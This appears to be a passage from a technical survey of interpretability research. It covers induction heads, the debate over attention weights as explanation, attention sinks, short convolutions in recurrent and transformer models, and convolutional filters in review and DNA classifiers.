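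The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 training snapshots of the large ones. They also suggested that the timing may coincide because models learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms of in-context learning possible. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, noted that relatively little was known about how varied these heads are and how they emerge.

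*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defined induction heads by their behaviour on exact repeats, but suggested that they also match similar tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later found a clear case in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the sentence "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the heads that retrieve "Sally" do so partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle and partly because it is a name.

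### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's answer before anyone had described induction heads. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied networks with a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text in both directions. The attention layer takes a weighted average of the LSTM's states, and a classifier makes its prediction from that average. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the heavily weighted words should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

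"Attention is not Explanation" compared how attention weights rank words with how two measures of importance rank them: how sensitive the output is to each word, and how much it changes when the word is removed. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.37 with sensitivity and about 0.3 with removal, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Replacing the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately raised the correlation with sensitivity to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from the LSTM, whose state at each word also contains information about the words around it. Attention weights apply to these states, although heat maps display them on the individual words.

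For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of a trained network. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste". Very different weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes on patients with diabetes, where a few words probably decide the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the prediction.

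In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to how Jain and Wallace built their alternative attention weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs one number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights produce the same result, but the existence of another set does not show that a model would ever compute it.

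Some of the tasks were also poor tests because they hardly needed attention. Models with equal weights on every word scored an F1 of 0.960 on one set of news articles, compared with 0.964 for models with learned attention. The gap was larger for diabetes notes (0.706 compared with 0.775).

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different from the original's as possible. This was harder than searching for different weights one text at a time, but it often worked. One of these models scored 0.905 on IMDB reviews, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69.

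In another test, they gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores. The anaemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases in hospital notes.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
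| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than those the simple classifier learned, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. On three of the four tasks, the adversary's weights were much less useful. This doesn't show that they misdescribe the adversary, because its LSTM can move information from "waste" to the state at "was", where attention can retrieve it. The simple classifier has no such state and receives only the word "was".

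Wiegreffe and Pinter disagree with Jain and Wallace less about the evidence than about what "explanation" means. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which gives a reasonable justification for the prediction, from a faithful one, which describes how the model actually reached it. A prediction can have several plausible explanations, but Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it is a problem for faithful explanation if very different weights can give the same prediction. Their own adversarial models produce such weights for some tasks. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a text may have several valid explanations and that their measures of importance are not a ground truth.

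*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes one source of ambiguity by subtracting the part of the weights that cannot affect the head's output. In the two-dimensional example above, shifting weight between (0, 1) and (0, 2) has no effect, so the method gives both tokens the same share. The weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 both become 0.2, 0.4, 0.4. This resolves cases in which the head's output is identical. The search by Jain and Wallace also allowed cases in which the outputs differ but a later layer happens to give the same prediction, and the method does not resolve those.

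### From weights to interventions

Elhage and colleagues treat the dispute as a question about how heads combine. A head's attention weights are straightforward to read if it acts alone on the original tokens, but misleading when earlier heads have helped form its queries, keys or values.

Induction is an example of both. A heat map of the induction head correctly shows that it attends to B before the model predicts B, but it doesn't show the role of the earlier A, without which the head would not have found B. A map of the previous-token head shows only that each token attends to its neighbour, which looks trivial. Sensitivity-based measures can also miss A's role. When a softmax already puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change to that position's key barely changes the weight, so these measures give A little importance even though it made the match possible.

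Researchers now usually ask narrower questions that they can test by intervening. Besides ablating heads, they can record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in another to see which effects pass through the values alone. Elhage and colleagues used fixed weights in their two-layer model and found that chains of heads, each copying what an earlier one had copied, had only a small effect on its predictions. They could therefore concentrate on individual heads and what determines where they attend. Researchers can also change a key without changing the value, which tests why a head attends to a position separately from what it copies.

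Jain and Wallace started the dispute by showing that a network could have reached the same answer with other attention weights. Head interventions instead test the role of the weights the network did compute.

### Attention sinks

In many transformers, heads put a large share of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Such a token is called an attention sink. Softmax weights have to add up to one, so a head can't give every position a weight of zero, even when no token is relevant. It can get nearly the same result by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The induction heads in the two-layer model did this when there was no match.

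Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a head has another way to contribute nothing. They multiplied its output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token:

gated output_t = (sum over j ≤ t of A_(t,j) v_j) × σ(W_g x_t)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is entry by entry. If the gate is near zero, the head outputs almost nothing, regardless of its attention weights.

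One experiment used versions of a language model with and without a gate. The model has 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. Without the gate, the first token received 46.7% of the attention, averaged over layers and heads, and 83% in one layer. With the gate, the average was 4.8%. Tests of other gates helped to show which of the gate's properties matter.

| Gate | First token's share of attention | Perplexity | Largest activation |
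|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 | 1,053 |
| On the output, separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.76 | 94 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 | 286 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 5.82 | 125 |
| On the output, same for every token | 36.4% | 5.92 | 471 |
| On the output, limited to the range 0.5 to 1 | 45.1% | 5.90 | 892 |

The gate in the bottom row depends on the current token, like the one that removed the sink, but it can never close, and the sink remained almost as strong as in the original model. A gate on the values can close, but it depends on the token the head reads from, so it cannot switch the head off for one query and leave it on for the next. Qiu and colleagues write that gating the values does not reduce attention to the first token, but they measured a drop in that token's share of attention from 46.7% to 29.7%.

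Sinks often occur together with a few extremely large activations in the residual stream, and some researchers thought these activations caused the sinks. As the last column shows, gating the values reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125. A substantial sink remained, so sinks do not require such extreme activations.

The large weight on a sink shows little about the token's content, but it sets how strongly the head writes, much as the gate does. If 47% of the attention goes to a token with an empty value, deleting that token and rescaling the other weights would nearly double what every other token contributes.

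Sinks seem to do little harm on texts of the length a model was trained for. On a long-text test at 32,000 tokens, smaller models scored 79.5 without the gate and 79.8 with it. After a further adjustment that extended the models to 128,000 tokens, they scored 31.7 without the gate and 58.8 with it at that length. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the adjustment disturbs the sinks that ordinary models rely on, but they have no theoretical explanation.

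### Why a head attends where it does

Interventions can show that a head matters, and W_QK gives the formula for its scores, but neither explains a particular score in readable terms. Kamath and colleagues address this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

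The method works because a score is linear in each of the two positions. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features u_f with strengths a_f, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features u_g with strengths b_g, then

score = sum over f and g of a_f b_g (u_fᵀ W_QK u_g) + remaining terms

Some terms contain constants or the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Each of the others belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most.

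One of the prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features stood out in the score between the last "Mary" and "Sue". With invented numbers, and every feature at strength 1, their contributions might be:

| Feature at "Mary" | "Token after Mary" at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
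| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

The total is 5. Another aunt's name elsewhere in the text would score only 2, so after the softmax "Sue" would get about 20 times as much weight. The pair in the top row is standard induction, while the other matches by meaning. Kamath and colleagues found that these two pairs contribute independently, that the mixed pairs contribute little, and that several other kinds of pair also contribute.

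Their earlier method, which drew graphs of how features influence one another, held the attention weights fixed. For "Aunt Sally", it showed only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The new version also calculates how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, using the head's W_OV and attention weight. This identifies the heads whose scores need explaining.

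To test the account, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", but not from the values. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Fewer than half as many were enough when they held the attention of the other heads fixed. If they had ablated one head at a time, they might have concluded that none mattered.

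Some results contradicted the researchers' expectations. When asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers yes. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others did so when they clashed. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer to no. The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23, apparently by detecting that 23 belongs to a series of numbers five apart, without first working out the sum.

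The method explains attention scores but does not fully explain weights, because a position's weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Researchers still have to search by hand for features that keep attention away from a competing position. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" left out word order, which must matter if a text mentions several aunts. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to an option because a "correct answer" feature was active there, but much of how the model had computed that feature lay in the parts of its activity that the reconstruction left unexplained. The examples also come from only a handful of prompts given to one model, and Kamath and colleagues do not expect a head to play the same role on all texts.

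A related approach splits the space that queries and keys share into low-dimensional parts, in which a query and key that line up produce a high attention score. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, first developed the method in a simplified setting. They then applied it to large language models and found parts for categories of meaning and for binding, which keeps track of which items in a text belong together.

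Both approaches break down the scores of individual heads, but a head may be the wrong unit to analyze. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary work on attention superposition, the possibility that a model spreads one pattern of attention over several heads while each head takes part in many patterns. Attention superposition could explain the number of heads needed to stop the model from repeating "Sally", but so could many redundant heads that each do the whole job.

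## Short convolutions in language models

In a transformer, induction takes two layers because an attention head first has to copy each token's identity to the position after it. A short convolution can make the same copy with a few weights and no attention. Mamba, DeltaNet and most of their relatives have one in every layer, usually with a filter that covers four positions:

y_t = w_0 ⊙ x_t + w_1 ⊙ x_(t-1) + w_2 ⊙ x_(t-2) + w_3 ⊙ x_(t-3)

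Here x_t is a vector and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so each coordinate has its own four weights. *Test-Time Forecasting* (2026) points out that most theoretical work on linear attention ignores the short convolution.

### One pair and a filter of two

In this example, a linear-attention layer reads the sequence C 3 C and should output 3. C is coded as (1, 0) and 3 as (0, 1). Each position stores its value under its key, and the last position reads the state with the query C. In the right-hand column, a filter is applied to the keys, with a weight of 0 on the current token and 1 on the previous token.

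| Position | Value | Key without the filter | Key with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | nothing |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | C |
| 3 | C | C | 3 |

Without the filter, the query matches the keys at positions 1 and 3. Both return C, so the output is (2, 0) and the layer repeats the key. With the filter, the query matches only the key at position 2, and the output is (0, 1), the code for 3. The filter also stores C under 3 at the last position, which does not affect the output here.

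Mamba applies one convolution to the layer's input and computes everything else from the result. Each coordinate has its own convolution weights, so some coordinates can carry the current token while others carry the previous one.

Short convolutions can play the same role in tasks other than recall. *Test-Time Forecasting* proves that a linear attention layer that runs repeatedly, with filters of size 2 in front of it, can carry out gradient descent on a rule for predicting the next state of a changing system. The filters pair each state with the next one, and the layer fits the rule to these pairs.

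### Where seven architectures join the key to the value

Arora and colleagues looked for this step in trained two-layer networks. Besides attention, Mamba and DeltaNet, they tested H3 (an early state space model), Hyena and BaseConv (both built on convolutions), and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention. They trained each architecture at residual stream widths from 16 to 256 dimensions and kept the best of several learning rates.

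They ran the test that had revealed induction in the attention network on all seven, corrupting the key and then restoring one activation at the input to the second layer. If restoring the activation at the value's position recovers the answer, that again indicates induction. If restoring the final query recovers it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer alone. If restoring the key recovers it, the second layer does the whole retrieval. The table gives the probability of the right answer at width 256.

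| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
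| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Attention and Based use induction. In Based, the convolution joins the key to the value, and linear attention then looks up the pair. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena appear to retrieve the answer in the first layer, without the intermediate step. Results from one-layer networks are consistent with this. Mamba answered 96.25% of queries correctly with one layer and 91.25% with two, while attention and Based failed with one layer.

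These restorations locate the work in a single layer of Mamba but don't show how that layer does it. When Arora and colleagues shortened Mamba's filter, recall failed at size 1, which covers only the current token, and appeared at size 2. They then restored only the output of the convolution, one position at a time. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution had moved the information about the key to the position of the next key. In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9, the convolution brings C and 3 together at F, where a filter of size 4 covers F, 3, C and 2. In the tenth network, the second layer moved this information to the position of the key's own value.

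Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba uses induction because it first joins the key to the value and then looks up the pair, even though both steps happen in one layer. The convolution makes the association, and the recurrence only retrieves it. But the route must vary with the filter. A filter of width two cannot bring C to F, which is two tokens away, so networks with that filter probably join the pair at the value. Koren and colleagues assumed this simpler arrangement when they described recall as hashing.

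A short filter is not enough for recall. Hyena also has one, but at width 256 it assigned the correct answer a probability of only 29.9%.

### Keys and values at varying distances

In associative recall, every value comes directly after its key, which suits a filter with fixed weights. Ordinary text is less regular. To say who ate the chicken in "John had chicken and Mary had pork", a model must link "chicken" to "John", and any number of words could separate them.

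Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, associative treecall. A random grammar generates strings of nested phrases, and the last symbol of each phrase is the parent of the others. The query is a symbol from the string, and the answer is its parent, which can be one or many tokens away.

Most architectures used the same mechanism as before, and Mamba did at least as well as any other at every width. Mamba trained without its convolution had failed completely at ordinary recall, but it did surprisingly well on treecall. At width 256 it scored 93.4%, ahead of Based (92.2%) and BaseConv (89.7%), though still below Mamba with the convolution. When the key was corrupted in the version without the convolution, restoring the activations at the value's position recovered most of the answer. This version had learned two-layer induction, using recurrent layers for both steps.

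Models succeed on treecall partly by memorising which pairings the grammar makes more likely. When Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the query–answer pairs from training, the widest attention network scored 95.6% on familiar pairs and 68.1% on new ones. The restorations pointed to largely the same mechanisms for both kinds of pair.

### Failure to learn and inability to represent

Oddly, Mamba without a convolution can learn induction on the harder task but not on the easier one. Training did not find a two-layer solution to the easier task, although one exists. Because Mamba's decay depends on the current token, the first layer could erase its state at every key and store only that key. At the next token, the state would still hold the key, so the first layer could copy it to the value's position and the second layer could do the lookup.

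An ablation on Based suggests the same kind of failure. When Arora and colleagues replaced its short filter with one that covers the whole sequence, recall almost disappeared, even though a long filter can approximate a short one if most of its weights are near zero.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, trained more than 3,000 networks to find out how much of the reported difference between architectures comes from training. In their version of recall, each sequence ends with several queries. Two-layer attention networks learned it over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly within a narrow window, which the coarser search of an earlier study could miss. With the learning rate tuned, one-layer networks had these accuracies:

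| One-layer network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without the convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without gating | 98% |
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with a convolution on the queries | 2% |
| Attention with a convolution on the keys | 99% |
| Attention with a convolution on the values | 99% |

When Okpekpe and Orvieto removed the convolution from Mamba, recall fell by one percentage point, whereas Arora and colleagues had found total failure. Both groups searched over learning rates, with Arora and colleagues covering 0.00003 to 0.03, so tuning may not be the whole explanation. Okpekpe and Orvieto also made 50 passes over the training data instead of 16 and trained on several queries per sequence, which gives the network more feedback from each example. It is unclear which difference restored recall. They also did not look inside the network without a convolution, so nobody has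 explained how it joins a key to its value in a single layer.

Given the conflict, the ablation shows only that networks without a convolution did not learn recall from that data, on that schedule, at those learning rates, not that recall requires a convolution. The interventions inside the trained networks avoid this objection because they test what those networks do, whatever other networks might have learned.

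The filter made an even larger difference for attention. A convolution on the keys raised a one-layer network's score from 2% to 99%, as expected from the example with C and 3. Olsson and colleagues had obtained a similar effect by mixing each key with the one before it. A filter on the values alone also succeeded, which is harder to explain because a filter that covers only earlier tokens cannot bring the 3 back to the C before it. Okpekpe and Orvieto offer no explanation. An analyst who searches for previous-token heads in a transformer with such filters may find none, because the heads no longer need to attend to the previous token.

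### Canon layers

Recurrent models have their filter inside the token mixer, but it can also go elsewhere in the layer. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, adds filters of size 4 at up to four points in every layer: before the mixer, inside it, before the MLP and inside the MLP. Each filter's output is added to its input rather than replacing it. Allen-Zhu calls these filters Canon layers, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at a delay. They increase a small transformer's parameters by less than 0.5%.

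They helped most on questions with several steps. In one synthetic task, the input lists the arrows of a cycle in random order, and the question asks which symbol lies k steps from a given one. If the arrows are C→A, A→B and B→C, two steps from A lead to C. Allen-Zhu trained 12-layer transformers on questions of up to eight steps. The plain transformer scored near zero even at four steps, while the one with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right. In a harder version, each symbol is five to seven tokens long, so a four-token filter cannot cover an arrow. The plain transformer failed completely, while the one with Canon layers was highly accurate at 16 steps.

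Joining neighbouring tokens saves at most one attention layer, which is too little to explain these gains. Models with filters in just the first layer recovered only a small part of them. In some runs, the filters helped the network learn multi-step questions much sooner but did not speed up its learning of one-step questions.

Allen-Zhu explains the benefit of the filters in terms of training. A network learns one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on. To add a step, training has to correct features in lower layers and at earlier tokens, and the filters give those corrections a short path. The learning curves fit this explanation but do not measure the corrections. Allen-Zhu describes the benefit as faster learning and expects that a plain transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited data and training.

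The filters help even if training never changes them. Networks with fixed random weights on the preceding tokens clearly outperformed the plain transformer. But the weights have to differ between coordinates. Adding 0.4 of the previous token's vector, 0.2 of the one before and 0.1 of the one before that, the same in every coordinate, can make a network worse.

A small example suggests why. Suppose a token has the code (1, 1). If the filter multiplies both channels by 0.4, the token's copy at the next position is (0.4, 0.4), which looks like a weak trace of the same token at that position. If the filter's weights are 0.4 and −0.4, the copy is (0.4, −0.4), which points in a different direction. In a stream with hundreds of dimensions, random weights give the copy from each distance a nearly unrelated direction, which later layers can learn to read. A trained filter's weights may therefore reveal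 little about its role, because the surrounding layers can adapt to almost any filter.

Canon layers also helped transformers that have no position encoding, which normally tells attention where each token is. Their performance rose from near zero to roughly the level of standard transformers. Arora and colleagues had seen the underlying problem in their recall task, where attention's score dropped from 100% to 5.6% without position encoding. An attention head needs information about order to pick out the previous token, and a convolutional filter has that information built in.

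In the same tasks, Mamba-2 without its built-in convolution fell to the level of gated linear attention, a simpler model that only adds pairs to a decaying state. Gated DeltaNet depended less on its convolution. Without it, the model failed at arithmetic with memorised tables and at parsing a grammar, but answered questions about text in its context almost as well as before.

### What holds at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters

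Most of these differences disappeared when Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. Changing the random seed alone moved benchmark scores by up to 4 points, and by more on some tests. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu repeated the comparison with 64 models trained on one to two trillion tokens. The table gives average scores without and with Canon layers on 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, after one trillion tokens.

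| Model | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| Gated linear attention | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

The recurrent models have their built-in convolution in both conditions, so their gains come from the filters at the other three points. The transformers with Canon layers also use position encoding in only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so their gains come from the two changes together.

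The gains are small but consistent for transformers. At every size, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. On MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers reached the final score of the one without them after training on about 28% fewer tokens.

Gated DeltaNet led gated linear attention by 0.4 to 1.1 points without the added filters, but with them the two were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses were nearly the same. Allen-Zhu suggests that the delta rule may do little more than mix neighbouring tokens. Boesch and Wee's results are consistent with this, since the delta-style correction helped their small networks far more without a convolution than with one.

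Equal scores are weak evidence that two mechanisms do the same thing. The delta rule and the filters could improve the same benchmarks by different means, and Gated DeltaNet still led by one point on MMLU at the largest size. Testing the claim would require intervening inside the trained models, as Arora and colleagues did with Mamba.

The filters did not give recurrent models reliable recall over longer distances. Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years, scattered through unrelated text, and asked for one of them. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best recurrent model with 8 billion parameters was right 68.2% of the time, even though five facts are far too few to fill its state. Both transformers of that size were right more than 97% of the time. On the same test with 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the Canon recipe raised transformer accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters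 from 39.8% to 93.1%.

Questions that required one extra step remained hard for every model. When the text gave one person's birth year and said only that a second person was born in the same year, most models identified the second person's birth year little more often than the 33% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between.

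### Filters that depend on the input

A fixed filter combines neighbouring tokens in the same way everywhere, but the right combination can depend on the words. In "the old can opener", "can" belongs with "opener", while in "the old can swim" it is a verb. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, let the model compute the filter afresh at each position from the current activations:

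y_t = w_0(t) ⊙ x_t + w_1(t) ⊙ x_(t-1) + w_2(t) ⊙ x_(t-2) + w_3(t) ⊙ x_(t-3)

A short convolution over four positions resembles attention over those positions, except that the weights do not depend on what the earlier tokens contain. It can therefore select a token by its position, such as two back, but not by whether its content matches the current token.

To compare fixed and input-dependent filters, Sieberling and colleagues built a recall task with keys of one to three tokens. Each key is followed by a marker giving its length, then by its value. One sequence might contain both the key a b c and the key b c. The network has to combine the preceding three tokens after the marker for three, but only the preceding two after the marker for two. No fixed filter can do both. One-layer transformers with input-dependent filters solved this task better than transformers of the same width with fixed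 filters or no filters.

They also trained language models with about 300 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. The table shows perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Model | No convolution | Fixed filter | Input-dependent filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.12 | 18.66 | 18.01 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.93 | 18.75 | 17.95 |
| Mamba-2 | 20.26 | 19.30 | 18.72 |

The fixed filter helped Mamba-2 about five times as much as it helped Gated DeltaNet, which fits Allen-Zhu's finding that Gated DeltaNet depends on it less. Input-dependent filters improved all three models further. For transformers with up to 2 billion parameters, the fitted trend implies that a model without the filters needs about 1.33 times as much computation to match the loss of a model with filters after the queries, keys and values, and about 1.6 times as much to match one with filters after every linear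 layer.

Only part of this benefit comes from mixing tokens, because an input-dependent filter also acts as a gate. Sieberling and colleagues also varied the filter's size. At size 1, the filter covers only the current token and can only rescale that token's coordinates, but it still lowered the transformer's perplexity from 19.12 to 18.42. This is about two-thirds of the improvement from a filter of size 4 with otherwise identical settings, which reached 18.10. Size 2 gave 18.17, size 3 gave 18.08, and larger filters brought no further gain.

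Designers of new models disagree about whether to use short convolutions. The recent recurrent models Mamba-3 and Raven do not have them, while two large open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), use them in attention and on the outputs of their layers.

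## Convolutional filters in text, DNA and game-playing networks

A short convolution in a language model mainly moves information between neighbouring tokens. In other networks, filters detect patterns. A filter's weighted sum is high where the inputs in its window resemble its weights. To name the pattern, researchers need something outside the network to compare it with. How much material is available for that comparison depends on whether the network processes reviews, processes DNA or plays a puzzle game.

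### Phrases in reviews

*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) studied small networks that label reviews as positive or negative. Each filter scores phrases of two to four words and has separate weights for each position, so a phrase's score is the sum of one score per word. Max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest score in the review, and the output layer combines these maxima. The table shows scores from one filter in a network trained on electronics reviews.

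| Phrase | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.3 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.5 |
| is extremely limited | 2.3 | 3.24 | −2.8 | 2.74 |
| is not useful | 2.3 | −3.4 | 3.96 | 2.86 |

If a review contains all three phrases, max-pooling keeps 9.5 and discards the rest. If it contains only "is not useful", max-pooling may keep 2.86 because nothing else scored higher. Jacovi and colleagues therefore looked for a threshold below which a filter's score could be ignored. They assigned each filter to the class for which it has the largest output weight. The threshold was the lowest score above which the network's prediction matched that class at least 75% of the time. With a threshold of 5, for example, 9.5 would stay and 2.86 would become zero.

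On film reviews, setting all scores below the thresholds to zero removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Earlier explanations of such networks had highlighted every pooled phrase, including those selected by accident. In one positive review, for example, a filter for the negative class picked out "fits perfectly" with a score of only 0.92.

A filter can register a word's absence. The −3.4 for "not" lowers the total so much that a phrase containing "not" rarely passes the threshold. A high score therefore indicates that words of praise are present and that "not" is missing from the middle.

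A filter can also respond to several kinds of phrase. Jacovi and colleagues took the phrases that passed one filter's threshold on Yelp reviews and grouped them by their word-by-word scores. In the larger group (83% of the phrases), which included "am so grateful" and "was super intriguing", the last word usually scored highest. The other 17% included phrases that began with "go wrong", where the first two words scored highest. The filter counts towards the positive class because "go wrong" on Yelp nearly always follows "can't" or "won't", though the phrase alone reads like a complaint.

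Picking the highest-scoring word for each position in the phrase is also misleading. For one filter this gives "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.0, while the best phrase that actually occurs is "still working perfect", which scores 6.42. Across that network's filters, the best real phrases scored about 30% lower than the best possible combinations. Training is unlikely to correct a high score for a word that never appears in a high-scoring phrase.

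The output weights show which class a filter supports, and the review labels show whether the network is right, but a reader has to name each group of phrases. One reader might summarise a group as "an intensifier followed by praise", and another might summarise it differently.

### Binding motifs in DNA

Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. DNA has four letters, so a first-layer filter that covers 19 positions is a table of 4 × 19 weights. Databases such as JASPAR store many known motifs in a similar format, so software can test whether a filter matches one of them. In *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network*, for example, first-layer filters matched the known motifs of several transcription factors, including CTCF and SOX9.

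*Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* (Koo and Eddy, 2019) investigated when such matches should appear. Koo and Eddy planted the motifs of 12 transcription factors in random DNA sequences of 200 letters and trained networks to detect which motifs were present. Each network had 30 filters of length 19 in its first layer and a second convolutional layer above it. In the main comparison, they varied only the pooling. Max-pooling keeps the highest score in each window, so larger windows discard more information about position.

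Suppose the motif is CACGTG, and the first layer has one filter for CAC and another for GTG. With small windows, the second layer can still detect that GTG comes directly after CAC, and so assemble the motif from the two halves. With windows of 25 letters, it may detect only that both halves occur in the same stretch, which is also true of GTGCAC. The first layer then has to detect the whole motif by itself.

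The table gives accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a sequence with a given motif above one without it.

| Pooling window | AUC | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

Networks with nearly the same accuracy thus had very different filters. The network without pooling did learn the motifs, since 85% of its second-layer filters matched one. Koo and Eddy also shortened the second-layer filters of a network with a pooling window of 2 to a single position, so they could not combine neighbouring fragments. The share of first-layer filters that matched a planted motif rose from 0.7% to 75%.

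With a window of 4, 45% of the filters matched a motif in JASPAR, but only 13% matched a motif that was in the data. A database match therefore doesn't show that a filter has learned a pattern relevant to the task. Koo and Eddy could tell which matches were relevant only because they had planted the motifs themselves. They also warn against judging a motif's importance by the number of filters that detect it, because some motifs are easier to find from random starting weights.

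On real DNA, 2% of first-layer filters matched a motif of the relevant transcription factors without pooling, compared with 75% with a pooling window of 25. Making the filters readable lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.918 to 0.903, but increasing the number of first-layer filters from 30 to 120 raised it to 0.920.

### Features in genome models

Newer genome models such as HyenaDNA and Evo 2 use convolutions that can span thousands of letters, so researchers cannot directly compare filters this long with short motifs. Instead, they train sparse autoencoders on a layer's activations and compare the resulting features with annotated genomes. These features describe the combined output of all the layers up to that point, so a match does not show what any individual filter detects.

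In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) extracted 8,192 features from the third layer of a small version of HyenaDNA and tested them on human chromosome 14. Some features tracked a single letter, such as C. Others matched known binding sites with fairly high precision (most of the positions where they were active lay in such a site), but their recall (the share of site positions they detected) varied. Some matches may be due to chance, since there were thousands of features to choose from, and Guan and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network.

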